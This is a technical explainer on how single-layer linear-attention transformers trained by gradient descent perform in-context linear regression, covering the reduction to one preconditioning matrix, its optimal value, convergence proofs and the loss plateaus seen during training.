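# In-context learning by linear transformers trained with gradient descent: what the theory proves about prediction error

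## In-context regression and what counts as error on the training distribution

In-context learning is the ability of a trained model to pick up a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. The model is usually a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models, and the input is its prompt. A prompt might list *maison → house* and *chat → cat* and then break off after *chien*, and a language model continues with *dog*. The same thing can happen with numbers. Here are three solved examples and an unsolved one:

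```
(1, 0) →  2
(0, 1) → -1
(1, 1) →  1
(3, 2) →  ?
```

A person who suspects that the output is a weighted sum of the two inputs can read the weights 2 and −1 off the first two lines, check them on the third, and answer 4. A transformer that answers 4 has to do something equivalent in a single pass through its layers, and the next prompt may need quite different weights. Theoretical work explains how a much simplified transformer, a single layer of "linear attention", learns to do this when trained on random problems of this kind, and how large its errors are.

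### The regression test

For a fixed input dimension d, each prompt is built from a random task vector w, N random inputs x_1, …, x_N and a random query input x_q. The label of each input is y_i = w·x_i (the sum of the coordinate-by-coordinate products), possibly with added random noise of variance ρ. The model receives the N input-label pairs and x_q, but not w or the label of x_q, which is the answer it must predict. In the prompt above, w is (2, −1) and N is 3.

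It is hard to tell whether a model trained on a large body of text learns a new task from the examples in its prompt or retrieves one learned in training. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) therefore trained a transformer from scratch on regression problems instead of text. The model was a small GPT-2-type network with 9.5 million parameters. It saw 64 new prompts at each of 500,000 training steps, and every prompt had its own 20-dimensional task vector. They measured, in effect, the squared error divided by the variance of the labels, so always answering zero scores 1. The trained model scored 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the best possible method here, reaches zero at 20 examples, since 20 equations determine 20 unknowns. Recall cannot account for the model's result, because the best match among all 32 million training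 vectors would still leave an error of about 0.2.

Two methods that need less computation did far worse than the transformer. One averages the products y_i x_i over the prompt to estimate w. A single linear attention layer computes a corrected version of this estimate.

Theorists took up the test because the right answers are known. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that regression has classical procedures, each optimal under stated conditions. Researchers can therefore check exactly which of these procedures a trained transformer imitates, which they cannot do for translation.

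The test used by Garg and colleagues shows what training on regression prompts can produce, but it doesn't describe how ordinary language models behave. In *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) gave such models up to 49 input-output pairs as text, with inputs of one to four dimensions. The errors were generally close to those of Gaussian-process regression, a Bayesian method that was given the process that generated the functions. Results for wider inputs are much less encouraging. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6, which stronger models have since succeeded, to classify rows of numeric tables in one pass without tools. From about 16 columns upward, it did no better on most datasets than guessing the most common class, while every classical method held steady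 or improved as columns were added. The small transformer of Garg and colleagues handles 20 dimensions because it was trained only on prompts of that kind.

### Attention, with the softmax and without it

A transformer receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens, which for present purposes are simply vectors. An attention layer lets each token collect information from the others. Trained matrices turn every token into a query, a key and a value, which Zhao likens to a request, an address and some stored content. (This "query" is an internal vector. It should not be confused with the query input x_q, although the token that carries x_q has one too.) To update a token, the layer takes the inner product of its query with the key of token j and obtains a score s_j, usually after dividing by the square root of the vectors' length to keep the numbers moderate. The softmax turns these scores into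 weights,

exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i),

which are positive and sum to 1. The layer then averages the values with these weights, passes the average through one more trained matrix, and adds the result to the token.

Linear attention omits the softmax, so the weight of token j is the score s_j itself, which this literature divides by N. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) makes no other change to the standard layer.

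The opening prompt shows how linear and softmax attention differ. Suppose the inputs serve as queries and keys, without rescaling, and the labels serve as values. The query input (3, 2) then has scores 3, 2 and 5 with the three examples. Linear attention predicts (3·2 + 2·(−1) + 5·1)/3 = 3. Softmax attention gives the examples weights of about 0.11, 0.04 and 0.84 and predicts 1.03. The correct answer is 4, and training is meant to improve on these untrained settings. Linear attention can predict values outside the range of the labels, here −1 to 2, but softmax attention cannot do so without later rescaling, because its prediction is a weighted average of the labels.

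Removing the exponentials mainly makes the mathematics easier. The layer's output becomes a polynomial in the entries of the prompt, and averages of polynomials over Gaussian inputs can be computed exactly. The output is still not linear in the prompt. Doubling every number in the example multiplies linear attention's prediction by eight, from 3 to 24, while the correct answer only doubles. Mechanisms of this kind are also of practical interest because they are becoming more common in real models, as Letey, Lu and colleagues (2026) note in *What can linear attention learn from nonlinear teachers in-context?*

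To feed a regression prompt to the layer, most of the theory stacks each input on top of its label and puts a zero where the missing label belongs. The opening prompt becomes

```
E =   1   0   1   3
      0   1   1   2
      2  -1   1   0
```

In general E has d + 1 rows and N + 1 columns. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, merge the key and query matrices into one matrix W_KQ, and the value matrix and the final output matrix into another, W_PV. The layer then computes

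E + W_PV E (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / N,

and its prediction is the bottom-right entry of the result, the place where the zero stood. The added copy of E contributes nothing there. This layout is a choice, and it matters: Garg and colleagues fed inputs and labels in as separate, alternating tokens, which leaves the network to work out which label belongs to which input. Pairing them in one column does that work in advance.

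### What training minimises

Training adjusts the entries of W_KQ and W_PV, written together as θ. Given n training prompts, the loss L(θ) is the average squared difference between the layer's predictions and the hidden labels. (Many papers put a factor of ½ in front, which does not move the minimum.) Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeating the step

θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ),

where the gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase and η is a small positive number, the learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which θ moves continuously according to dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). For the toy loss a²/2, ten steps with η = 0.1 take a from 1 to 0.35, and the flow over the same total time takes it to 0.37. The flow is easier to analyse. The price is that a theorem about it gives no guarantee for any particular step size.

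A loss over n prompts depends on which prompts were sampled. As n grows without limit, it converges to the population loss, the mean squared error over the whole distribution of prompts. Zhang and colleagues study gradient flow on the population loss, with inputs from a Gaussian distribution with covariance matrix Λ and a new Gaussian task vector for each prompt. An experiment can approximate training on the population loss by never using a prompt twice, and both Garg and colleagues and von Oswald and colleagues generated new tasks at every step.

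A layer trained on a fixed set of prompts, by contrast, can fit their peculiarities. In *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025) simplify the layer until its prediction is linear in the trained parameters, add a small penalty on large parameters, and derive the minimum in closed form without following the training. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (2026) keep the same zero-label matrix and solve the gradient flow on a finite set of prompts exactly, so the error at every moment of training can be computed from the data.

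### Yardsticks for a prediction

Whether an error of 0.1 is good depends on what error was achievable. One point of comparison is ordinary least squares, which picks the vector v that minimises the total squared error Σ(y_i − v·x_i)² on the prompt's examples and then predicts v·x_q. For the opening prompt, this gives v = (2, −1) and a prediction of 4. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, many vectors fit the examples perfectly, and the shortest is used by convention.

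Noise makes least squares unreliable, above all when the number of examples is close to d. Ridge regression guards against this by adding a penalty λ|v|² to the misfit. If X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs and y the list of labels, it yields

v = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy.

With λ = 1, the opening prompt gives v = (1.125, −0.375) and a prediction of about 2.6. This makes the prediction less accurate when the labels are exact, but moderate shrinkage toward zero lowers the expected error when the labels are noisy.

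The best amount of shrinkage depends on the distribution of tasks. The Bayes-optimal predictor is the mean of the hidden label given the prompt, computed with full knowledge of how prompts are generated, and no other method has a smaller expected squared error. If the coordinates of w are independent Gaussians with variance 1 and the noise has variance ρ, this predictor is ridge regression with λ = ρ. As the noise goes to zero, it becomes least squares, which is why least squares was the right standard for Garg and colleagues.

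Suppose instead that the tasks come from a finite list w_1, …, w_k, each equally likely. Ridge regression is then no longer optimal. The optimal predictor uses an average of the vectors on the list, weighting w_j in proportion to exp(−R_j/2ρ), where R_j is the total squared error of w_j on the prompt's examples. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) use this predictor as a benchmark in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, and Lu and colleagues adopt it from them. The predictor in effect identifies which task on the list the prompt came from, but it cannot represent a task far from all of them.

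### Three kinds of error

The question of whether a trained model generalises therefore has three parts. In-distribution error is the expected squared error on new prompts generated as in training, with new inputs and noise but task vectors from the same list. New-task error is the expected squared error when w is a new draw from the underlying Gaussian instead of a vector from that list. Lu and colleagues define both and calculate them separately. Error under shift is the error after the prompt distribution itself has changed, such as when the inputs have a different covariance or the labels no longer follow a linear rule.

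If each training prompt uses a newly drawn task vector, error on the training distribution and error on new tasks from that distribution are the same. This holds for the population loss of Zhang and colleagues and for the main experiment of Garg and colleagues. A small error in these settings does not establish that the error stays small when the distribution shifts. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the task vector at test time, their model's error after 40 examples rose from 0.0006 to about 0.03. Tripling the inputs instead raised it to 0.58, although least squares solves the rescaled problem as easily as the original.

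With a finite list of training tasks, a predictor can have no error on the training distribution and a large error on new tasks. Suppose all training prompts use a single task vector w_1, with no noise and inputs that vary equally in all directions. The weighted average then has only one member, so the Bayes-optimal prediction is w_1·x_q regardless of the examples, and its in-distribution error is zero. On a new task w, the prediction is off by (w − w_1)·x_q. Because w and w_1 are independent draws, their contributions to the squared error add. The error is typically about twice the variance of the labels, which is larger than the error from always predicting zero.

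A linear attention layer cannot ignore the examples altogether, but when it is trained on a single task it predicts almost as if it did. In the reduced form used in most of this theory, it predicts x_q·Aβ, where β is the average of the products y_i x_i and A is the trained matrix. If w_1 is the only task, the best A sends every β to some multiple of w_1. The size of that multiple varies randomly because it depends on the average of N squared Gaussian variables. With the best scaling, this variation adds an error of 2/(N + 2) of the label variance, which is less than 0.05 for N = 40. This low in-distribution error does not show that the layer can learn new tasks in context. On a new task w in 20 dimensions, the same layer can pick up only the part of w that lies along w_1, and a short calculation puts its error at 0.97 of the label variance.

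Full transformers show the same gap between training tasks and new ones when trained on few tasks. In eight-dimensional experiments by Raventós and colleagues, models trained on up to about 64 task vectors were close to optimal on those tasks but did much worse than ridge regression on new ones.

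## How an attention layer reduces to one trained matrix

For 20-dimensional inputs, the two trained matrices of a linear attention layer, W_KQ and W_PV, contain 882 numbers, while the matrix A in the formula x_q·Aβ contains 400. Algebra alone is enough to remove half of the 882, because they never affect the prediction. A symmetry argument, which holds only under certain conditions, removes another 40. One of the remaining 401 is a scale factor, which multiplies the other 400 to give A.

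### Four terms

The prediction is the bottom-right entry of W_PV E (Eᵀ W_KQ E) / N. The bottom-right entry of a matrix product depends only on the last row of the first factor and the last column of the last one, so the prediction equals

(last row of W_PV) · (E Eᵀ / N) · W_KQ · (x_q, 0).

The last column of W_KQ is multiplied by the zero after x_q, so it does not affect the prediction. The rows of W_PV above the bottom one do not affect it either.

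Write the last row of W_PV as (p, c), where p is a vector with d entries and c is a number. Write the first d columns of W_KQ as a d × d block B with a row r beneath it. The matrix in the middle splits in the same way:

```
E Eᵀ / N  =   S + x_q x_qᵀ/N     β
              βᵀ                 s
```

S is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the examples, β is the average of y_i x_i, and s is the average of y_i². For the opening prompt, E Eᵀ is

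```
11   7   3
 7   6   0
 3   0   6
```

and dividing by N = 3 gives β = (1, 0) and s = 2. Multiplying out the blocks leaves a sum of four terms.

| Term | What it takes from the labels |
|---|---|
| c βᵀB x_q | how they vary with the inputs |
| c s (r·x_q) | only their average squared size |
| pᵀ(S + x_q x_qᵀ/N)B x_q | nothing |
| (p·β)(r·x_q) | the part of β that lies along p |

Lu and colleagues infer from this sum how the layer could solve the task. Without noise, β equals Sw, and with many examples S is close to the input covariance Λ. If cBᵀ is close to the inverse of Λ, then c βᵀB x_q is close to w·x_q, the correct answer.

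### Why p and r can be zero

Zhang and colleagues start training with p and r at zero and prove that gradient flow on the population loss keeps them there. Their proof uses the symmetry of the task vectors about zero, which gives every prompt an equally likely mirror prompt with the same inputs, task vector −w and labels of opposite sign. With p and r at zero, the layer's error also changes sign between the two prompts, while the derivatives of the prediction with respect to p and r stay the same because they depend on the examples only through S and s. The gradient of the loss averages error times derivative, so each prompt cancels its mirror and the gradient with respect to p and r is zero. *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) relies on the same kind of initialization for a layer with separate query, key and value matrices.

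Mirror prompts also show that the best full layer is no better than the best layer with p = r = 0. This needs its own argument because a parameter can stay at zero even when another value would give a lower loss. With B as the identity, c = 1, p = 0 and r = (0.1, 0), the term c s (r·x_q) adds 0.6 to the prediction on both prompts. On the opening prompt, it moves the prediction from 3 to 3.6, closer to the correct 4. On the mirror prompt, it moves the prediction from −3 to −2.4, further from the correct −4. The sum of the two squared errors rises from 2 to 2.72. The label-free term pᵀ(S + x_q x_qᵀ/N)B x_q raises the error in the same way, since it too keeps its sign when the answer changes sign. The remaining term, (p·β)(r·x_q), does not have this problem, but it equals x_q·(r pᵀ)β, and a change in B can produce the same effect.

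Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, prove this differently for Gaussian inputs and tasks. They split the loss into d parts, one for each coordinate of the task vector. Each part is convex in a matrix of parameter products, so a point where all their gradients are zero minimizes the whole loss. They find such a point with p and r equal to zero.

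These arguments fail when the task vectors share a nonzero mean, which requires a richer model. They also require the whole population of prompts, because a finite training set will hardly ever contain a prompt's exact mirror and the cancellation is then only approximate. Lu and colleagues, who study finite training sets, give a looser reason for dropping p: their inputs and tasks have no preferred direction, so there is no useful direction for a fixed vector p. They set p to zero but keep r as an extra column next to the d × d matrix, which does not complicate their analysis. With p set to zero, the prediction is linear in the products cB and cr, and fitting those products is an ordinary ridge regression.

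With both p and r at zero, c and B matter only through their product A = cBᵀ, and the prediction becomes

x_q·Aβ.

In this reduced layer, β averages over however many examples the prompt contains at test time. The query's own token drops out of the formula because it entered only through x_q x_qᵀ/N. Ahn and colleagues mask that token out of the keys and values, while Zhang and colleagues leave it in, but both get the same reduced layer.

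### The opening prompt by hand

The average of y_i x_i over the three examples is

β = [2·(1, 0) − 1·(0, 1) + 1·(1, 1)] / 3 = (1, 0).

If A is the identity, the prediction is (3, 2)·(1, 0) = 3. A different matrix gets the answer exactly right:

```
A  =    2  -1
       -1   2
```

This A turns β into the true task vector, (2, −1), and changes the prediction to 4. It is the inverse of S, so it would recover any task vector from these three inputs.

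However, training produces a single A for all prompts, while S differs between prompts. Suppose another prompt has the inputs (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1), each with the label 1. Only the task vector (1, 0) fits, so the correct answer for (3, 2) is 3. β is again (1, 0), so the reduced layer makes the same prediction for both prompts, whatever A is, although the correct answers are 4 and 3. Least squares gets both right because it uses S as well as β.

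### One step of gradient descent

The formula x_q·Aβ has a second reading, which gave this literature its best-known claim. Suppose someone fits a vector v to the prompt's examples by gradient descent on the least-squares loss

R(v) = (1/2N) Σ (v·x_i − y_i)².

The gradient of half the mean squared error is the average of (v·x_i − y_i)x_i. At v = 0 this is −β, where β is the average of y_i x_i, so one step with learning rate η leads to v = ηβ and the prediction η x_q·β. The reduced layer makes the same prediction when A = ηI. For other matrices, the step is Aβ, so A is a preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others.

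On the opening prompt with η = 1, the single layer takes only the first step, which reaches v = (1, 0) and gives a prediction of 3. A second step would reach (4/3, −1/3) and give 3.33, and with further steps the prediction would approach 4.

von Oswald and colleagues gave explicit weights that carry out such a step. The key and query matrices copy the input part of each token and delete the label. For a start from zero, the value matrix copies the label with its sign reversed, and the projection matrix multiplies everything by η/N. The layer then leaves every input alone and subtracts from each label the part that the new v explains. With η = 1, the labels 2, −1 and 1 of the opening prompt become 1, −1 and 0. The zero in the query token becomes −3, and a final change of sign gives the prediction 3. A second layer could treat the leftover labels as a new regression problem, which is how the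 construction extends to several layers.

They also checked whether training finds these weights. They trained a single linear attention layer from small initial weights on prompts with ten examples in ten dimensions, and compared it with one gradient step whose learning rate they had tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two made nearly the same predictions on new tasks. Once they corrected for the arbitrary scaling between c and B, the trained matrices matched the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights left the loss unchanged. These runs didn't force p and r to zero, so they support the reduction in a case that the theorem of Zhang and colleagues doesn't cover.

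Two different gradient descents are in play here, and the word "learning" can refer to either.

| | Training the layer | The step the layer imitates |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | the entries of W_KQ and W_PV | the vector v |
| Loss | error on the hidden query labels, averaged over prompts | error on the labelled examples of one prompt |
| Number of steps | thousands | one |
| Step size | a learning rate set by the researcher | the matrix A, a product of training |

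The vector v describes the layer's arithmetic and is not stored anywhere in the layer. Von Oswald and colleagues say that their trained transformers become "mesa-optimizers", meaning learned models that themselves run an optimisation. The term seems generous for a single layer, because the layer computes one weighted sum and never evaluates a loss.

The description is also less informative than it sounds, because it applies to every reduced layer. Each one computes x_q·Aβ, which is one preconditioned step even if A is random and untrained, though a badly chosen A may move the step in a direction that increases the loss. Training determines A, and the substantive theorems concern which A is best.

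### Which matrix is best

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, study inputs that vary equally in all directions, Gaussian tasks and noisy labels. They allow any key, query and value matrices and any output vector. They prove that every setting of these parameters that minimises the population loss gives the prediction of a plain gradient step, η Σ y_i x_i·x_q, for one particular η.

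Mahankali and colleagues begin their proof with the Bayes-optimal predictor, which is ridge regression with λ = ρ. The layer's loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the weight vector that the layer effectively uses and the ridge vector. The layer can't reduce this distance to zero, because ridge regression requires the inverse of XᵀX + ρI and the layer's output is only a low-degree polynomial in the prompt. They then replace the ridge vector in the loss with η Σ y_i x_i and show that the gradient stays the same at every setting of the weights, so the loss changes only by a constant. The gradients match because of two symmetries. Products of an odd number of labels average to zero, and rotating all inputs leaves the distribution unchanged, so the averaged matrices in the calculation are multiples of the identity. The layer can match the new target exactly, and doing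 so minimises the loss.

The right η is the one that brings Σ y_i x_i closest to the ridge vector on average. For these distributions it works out to 1/(N + d + 1 + ρ), so that

A = N/(N + d + 1 + ρ) · I.

With three noiseless examples in two dimensions, the optimal A is half the identity. On the opening prompt, this layer predicts 1.5, which is further from 4 than the full step's 3. The layer is optimal only on average over random prompts of this size, where the half step has half the expected squared error of the full step. This is because β varies so much with only three examples that a full step often overshoots.

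A plain step no longer suffices when some input directions vary more than others. Zhang and colleagues point out that with many examples β approaches Λw, not w. If the two input coordinates have variances 1 and 0.1, the second coordinate of w comes out ten times too small, and no single learning rate can correct both. Ahn and colleagues find the best matrix for this case. For noiseless labels and task vectors with independent coordinates of variance 1, it is

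A = G⁻¹, where G = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr Λ/N)I.

Here tr Λ is the sum of the input variances. Given the reduction, the formula takes only a few lines to derive. The best A is the one that gives the best linear guess of w from β, and it satisfies

A · E[ββᵀ] = E[wβᵀ],

where E denotes the average over prompts. Since β = Sw, the right-hand side is E[S] = Λ, and E[ββᵀ] is E[S²]. Squaring S multiplies every example with every example. Two different examples contribute Λ² on average. An example paired with itself contributes 2Λ² + (tr Λ)Λ, by the formula for fourth moments of a Gaussian, and such pairs make up a fraction 1/N of the total. The sum is GΛ, so A = Λ(GΛ)⁻¹ = G⁻¹. Label noise would add ρ/N to each diagonal entry of G, in agreement with the result of Mahankali and colleagues.

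As N grows, G approaches Λ and the layer corrects fully for the unequal variances, but with few examples it corrects only partly. For variances 1 and 0.1, full correction would multiply the two coordinates of β by 1 and 10. With N = 10, the best multipliers are 0.83 and 4.5, and with N = 1,000 they are 0.998 and 9.9. A smaller multiplier makes sense for the low-variance coordinate because chance correlations between the two coordinates add part of the high-variance one to the low-variance entry of β, and a multiplier of 10 would amplify this error. Ahn and colleagues compare the term tr Λ/N to a regulariser, the kind of penalty used in ridge regression, and its strength depends on the number of examples and the variance of the inputs.

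How much the layer should shrink its predictions also depends on the tasks. Mahankali and colleagues consider task vectors with covariance Λ⁻¹, so directions with little input variance carry large weights and every direction contributes equally to the labels. A change of variables reduces this problem to the equal-variance case, and the best A is an exact multiple of Λ⁻¹ for every N.

Both papers characterise the best weights but do not prove that training reaches them, which requires a separate argument. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) takes the optimum of Ahn and colleagues as its pretrained model and analyses the fine-tuning of that model.

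### What the reduction leaves out

Merging the key and query matrices into W_KQ assumes that their product can be any matrix. In practice an attention head usually maps tokens to shorter keys and queries, which limits the rank of the product. Lu and colleagues exclude such limits by assumption. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) shows that the best single linear attention layer of limited rank keeps the directions in which the task vectors vary most and ignores the rest. If tasks and inputs vary equally in 20 directions and the rank is 5, at least three quarters of the label variance remains as error, however many examples the prompt contains, and a theorem that assumes an unrestricted A does not account for this error.

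When the rank is unrestricted, merged and separate matrices can represent the same predictions, so they have the same best prediction error, but they can train differently. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026), which merges the two matrices, cites earlier work in which the merged and separate versions followed markedly different paths during training. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares the two versions directly and finds that both ended near the same diagonal solution when training prompts were plentiful. With fewer prompts than the square of the dimension, the separate matrices ended with lower error on new prompts. Results about the optimum of the population loss are therefore safer to apply to separate matrices than results about training speed or small training sets. Merging is still common. Bai and Huang merge keys and queries and also fix the value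 matrix to the identity, which makes p = 0 and c = 1 by construction.

The reduction also drops the softmax, the feed-forward layers, the normalisation and all layers after the first. If the reduced layer still predicts well, in-context regression does not require these components, although a full transformer may do it in another way. Poor predictions may occur because the reduced layer cannot use S, a limit that a deeper network may not have.

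The derivation assumes tokens that already pair each input with its label. When von Oswald and colleagues supplied inputs and labels as separate tokens, a two-layer attention network matched only one step of gradient descent. Its first layer had apparently learned to copy each label next to its input, and they could train the network only after restoring the softmax in that layer.

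## Why gradient descent reaches the best setting, and how the error falls on the way

The best matrix for the reduced layer is A = G⁻¹, but training adjusts A only through the number c and the matrix B, whose product is A. A loss that depends on a product can be flat at points far from the optimum, and gradient descent could stall there. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that it doesn't stall if it starts from a suitable point. Later work found that when training starts from small values, the error hardly changes for a long time and then drops sharply, either once or in several steps, depending on how the layer stores its keys and queries.

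### The convergence theorem

The theorem covers gradient flow on the population loss for the merged layer. It assumes Gaussian inputs, noiseless labels, task vectors whose coordinates are independent with variance 1, and two conditions on the start of training.

The start must be balanced, which means that c² equals the sum of the squared entries of B. To achieve this, c starts at a positive number σ, and B starts at σ times a matrix MMᵀ, scaled so that its squared entries sum to 1. M can be random. All the other weights start at zero. The start must also be small enough that

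σ² √d ‖G‖ < 2,

where ‖G‖ is the largest eigenvalue of G. Under these conditions, gradient flow converges to a global minimum of the population loss, and A = cBᵀ converges to G⁻¹.

Many pairs of c and B produce this A, and training ends at the balanced one. In the earlier example with input variances 1 and 0.1 and ten examples per prompt, σ must be below 1.08. The flow then takes c to 2.15 and the diagonal entries of B to 0.38 and 2.12. Multiplying these entries by c gives 0.83 and 4.5, the best multipliers for this case. The random matrix M does not affect where training ends.

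### One input dimension

In one dimension, the whole course of training has a formula. Let the inputs have variance 1. Then B is a single number b, A is the product a = cb, and G is 1 + 2/N. On a prompt with task w, the layer in effect estimates w as aSw, where S is the average of the squared inputs. S has mean 1 and mean square G, so the mean squared error is

1 − 2a + Ga².

The error is a parabola in a, with its lowest point at a = 1/G, but it is not convex in c and b. A convex function is never higher at the midpoint between two points than at both of them. The settings (c, b) = (1, 1/G) and (−1, −1/G) are both optimal, yet the error rises to 1 at their midpoint, (0, 0), where the layer always predicts zero.

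The gradient is also zero at (0, 0), so a layer that starts exactly there never learns. Gradient flow on half the mean squared error follows the equations

dc/dt = b(1 − Ga) and db/dt = c(1 − Ga).

Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other, so two small weights both move slowly. If they start equal, they stay equal, and their product obeys

da/dt = 2a(1 − Ga).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population that grows exponentially until it runs short of resources. Its solution is

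a(t) = a(0)e²ᵗ / (1 + G a(0)(e²ᵗ − 1)).

Suppose N = 20, so that G = 1.1, and let c and b both start at 0.01. Then a starts at 0.0001 and ends at 0.909.

| Time t | a | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.039 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| 6 | 0.86 | 0.093 |
| 7 | 0.90 | 0.091 |

The product reaches half its final value at about t = 4.6, or about 460 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01. By t = 3 it has grown almost 400-fold, but the error has fallen by only 8%. The error plateaus for a long time and then drops suddenly, although a grows at a nearly constant percentage rate throughout the plateau. Making the starting weights 10 times smaller delays the drop by only 2.3 units of time, because the growth is exponential.

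The plateau comes from splitting one number, a, into two factors. If training adjusted a directly, the equation would be da/dt = 1 − Ga, and a would be halfway to its final value at t = 0.63, with no plateau. Bai and Huang hold the value weight fixed, which gives them linear equations like this one that they can solve exactly.

The signs of the starting weights also matter. If c = 0.01 and b = −0.01, both weights shrink to the useless point (0, 0). The theorem excludes this case because σ is positive and MMᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. In one dimension, this failure also requires the weights to start with exactly equal magnitudes. The flow keeps c² − b² constant, so if the magnitudes differ, the weights can't both reach zero, and a goes to 1/G. Exact balance therefore simplifies the analysis here but isn't needed for convergence.

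### Why the flow cannot get stuck

For more than one dimension, Zhang, Frei and Bartlett begin by writing the prediction as a quadratic form uᵀHu, where the vector u lists the weights and the matrix H depends only on the prompt. In one dimension, u is (c, b), and H has zeros on its diagonal and βx_q/2 in its other two entries. Its eigenvalues are βx_q/2 and −βx_q/2, so the prediction curves upward in one direction and downward in another. In higher dimensions, H also almost always has negative eigenvalues, so the standard guarantees for convex problems do not apply.

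Averaging the gradient over all prompts gives the equations of motion:

dB/dt = cΛ² − c² GΛBΛ

dc/dt = tr(Λ²Bᵀ) − c tr(GΛBΛBᵀ)

Here tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. These are d² + 1 coupled equations, or 401 for 20-dimensional inputs. The weights p and r, which the reduction dropped, stay at zero.

The first equation implies that B stops changing only if cB = G⁻¹, which is the optimum, or if c = 0, where training could stall. The rest of the proof shows that c stays away from zero.

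When c = 0, the layer predicts zero on every prompt. The bound on σ ensures that the starting loss is lower than the loss at c = 0. Gradient flow never increases the loss, so c can't reach zero.

Balance also keeps c from approaching zero. Multiplying the first equation by Bᵀ and taking the trace gives the same right-hand side as multiplying the second equation by c, so the flow keeps c² equal to the sum of the squared entries of B. If c were tiny, B would be too, and the loss would be close to that of always predicting zero, which is higher than the starting loss. So c stays above some fixed positive number.

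From this lower bound, they derive a Polyak-Łojasiewicz inequality, named after two mathematicians:

|∇L|² ≥ μ (L − L_min), with μ > 0.

The slope of the loss can be small only where the loss is already close to its minimum. The loss surface may still be non-convex and have many minima, but training never passes through a flat region where the loss is above its minimum. Under gradient flow the loss falls at the rate |∇L|², so the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt), which proves that the loss converges to its minimum.

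The inequality is much less informative about how long training takes. In the one-dimensional example, the ratio of |∇L|² to the excess loss is 4Ga, which rises from 0.00044 at the start to 4 at the end. The theorem needs a single μ that holds for the whole run, so the low starting ratio limits μ. In the example with variances 1 and 0.1, let σ be 0.1 and let B start as a multiple of the identity. The formula for μ then guarantees that the excess loss halves within about 35,000 units of time, but solving the equations shows that it halves by about t = 2.

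The bound on σ is also stricter than necessary, at least in one dimension. There it requires a to start below 2/G, twice its best value, but a still decreases to 1/G if it starts higher.

### Merged keys and queries give one sudden drop

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Yedi Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole path of training instead of only its end. The first author of the convergence theorem is a different Zhang, Ruiqi Zhang. The 2025 paper allows several attention heads, which compute attention in parallel with separate weights and add their outputs. With merged keys and queries, each head has its own c and B.

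Their main tool is to write the prediction x_q·Aβ as a weighted sum of the d² products of a coordinate of x_q with a coordinate of β, which they collect in a vector z. In the opening prompt, β is (1, 0) and x_q is (3, 2), so the products are 3, 2, 0 and 0. The matrix that gave the correct answer assigns the first two the weights 2 and −1, so the prediction is 2·3 − 1·2 = 4. They call z a cubic feature because each entry multiplies a label, an input coordinate and a query coordinate.

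Seen this way, the layer is a two-layer linear network with input z, which is among the best-understood models in neural network theory. The network's first layer contains the entries of the B matrices, and its second contains the c values. The original layer and this network have the same formula, so they train identically from any shared starting weights and with any shared optimiser.

Training thus fits an ordinary linear regression across prompts, with z as the input and the hidden label as the target. The fitted coefficients are the entries of G⁻¹. When the layer applies them to a single long prompt, its prediction is close to that of least squares on that prompt's examples.

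For the merged layer, there are only two kinds of prediction at which training can stand still: always predicting zero, and predicting optimally. The first is unstable. From small random weights, the loss stays on a plateau near the zero prediction and then drops once. The time needed to leave the plateau is about

ln(1/s) / ‖Λ²‖,

where s is the initial size of one layer's weights and ‖Λ²‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of Λ². For inputs that vary equally in all directions with variance 1, they solve the whole time course. The solution is again a logistic curve, but with growth rate 2√d instead of 2. Extra dimensions speed up the escape because all d diagonal entries of B push c in the same direction. With 20 dimensions, 40 examples and weights of initial size 0.01, the halfway point comes at about t = 1.15, compared with 4.6 in the one-dimensional example.

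The layer learns different directions at different speeds, even though the loss has only one drop. In the example with variances 1 and 0.1, the multiplier for the first coordinate is halfway to its final value by about t = 2.4, and the multiplier for the second by about t = 160. The second multiplier doesn't go through another plateau, because both coordinates share the same c, which has already grown. The slow part is hard to see in the loss, since the mean squared error falls from 1.1 to about 0.27 in the initial drop and then drifts down to 0.23.

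### Separate keys and queries give a series of steps

A standard transformer trains its key and query matrices separately. The simplest version gives each head one key vector k, one query vector q and one value weight c, so the head contributes

c (k·β)(q·x_q)

to the prediction. With at least d such heads, the layer can represent every matrix A, and its best possible error is the same as before. The path to it is different because each head now multiplies three trained quantities instead of two.

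The difference is already large in one dimension. If c, k and q start equal, they stay equal, and each obeys dc/dt = c² − Gc⁵. With the same start of 0.01 and N = 20, the layer reaches half its final response at about t = 99, compared with 4.6 for the merged layer. Each weight's initial gradient is the product of two other small weights, 0.01 · 0.01, so growth begins 100 times more slowly than in the merged layer. Halving the starting weights doubles the length of the plateau, but adds only 0.7 to the merged layer's waiting time.

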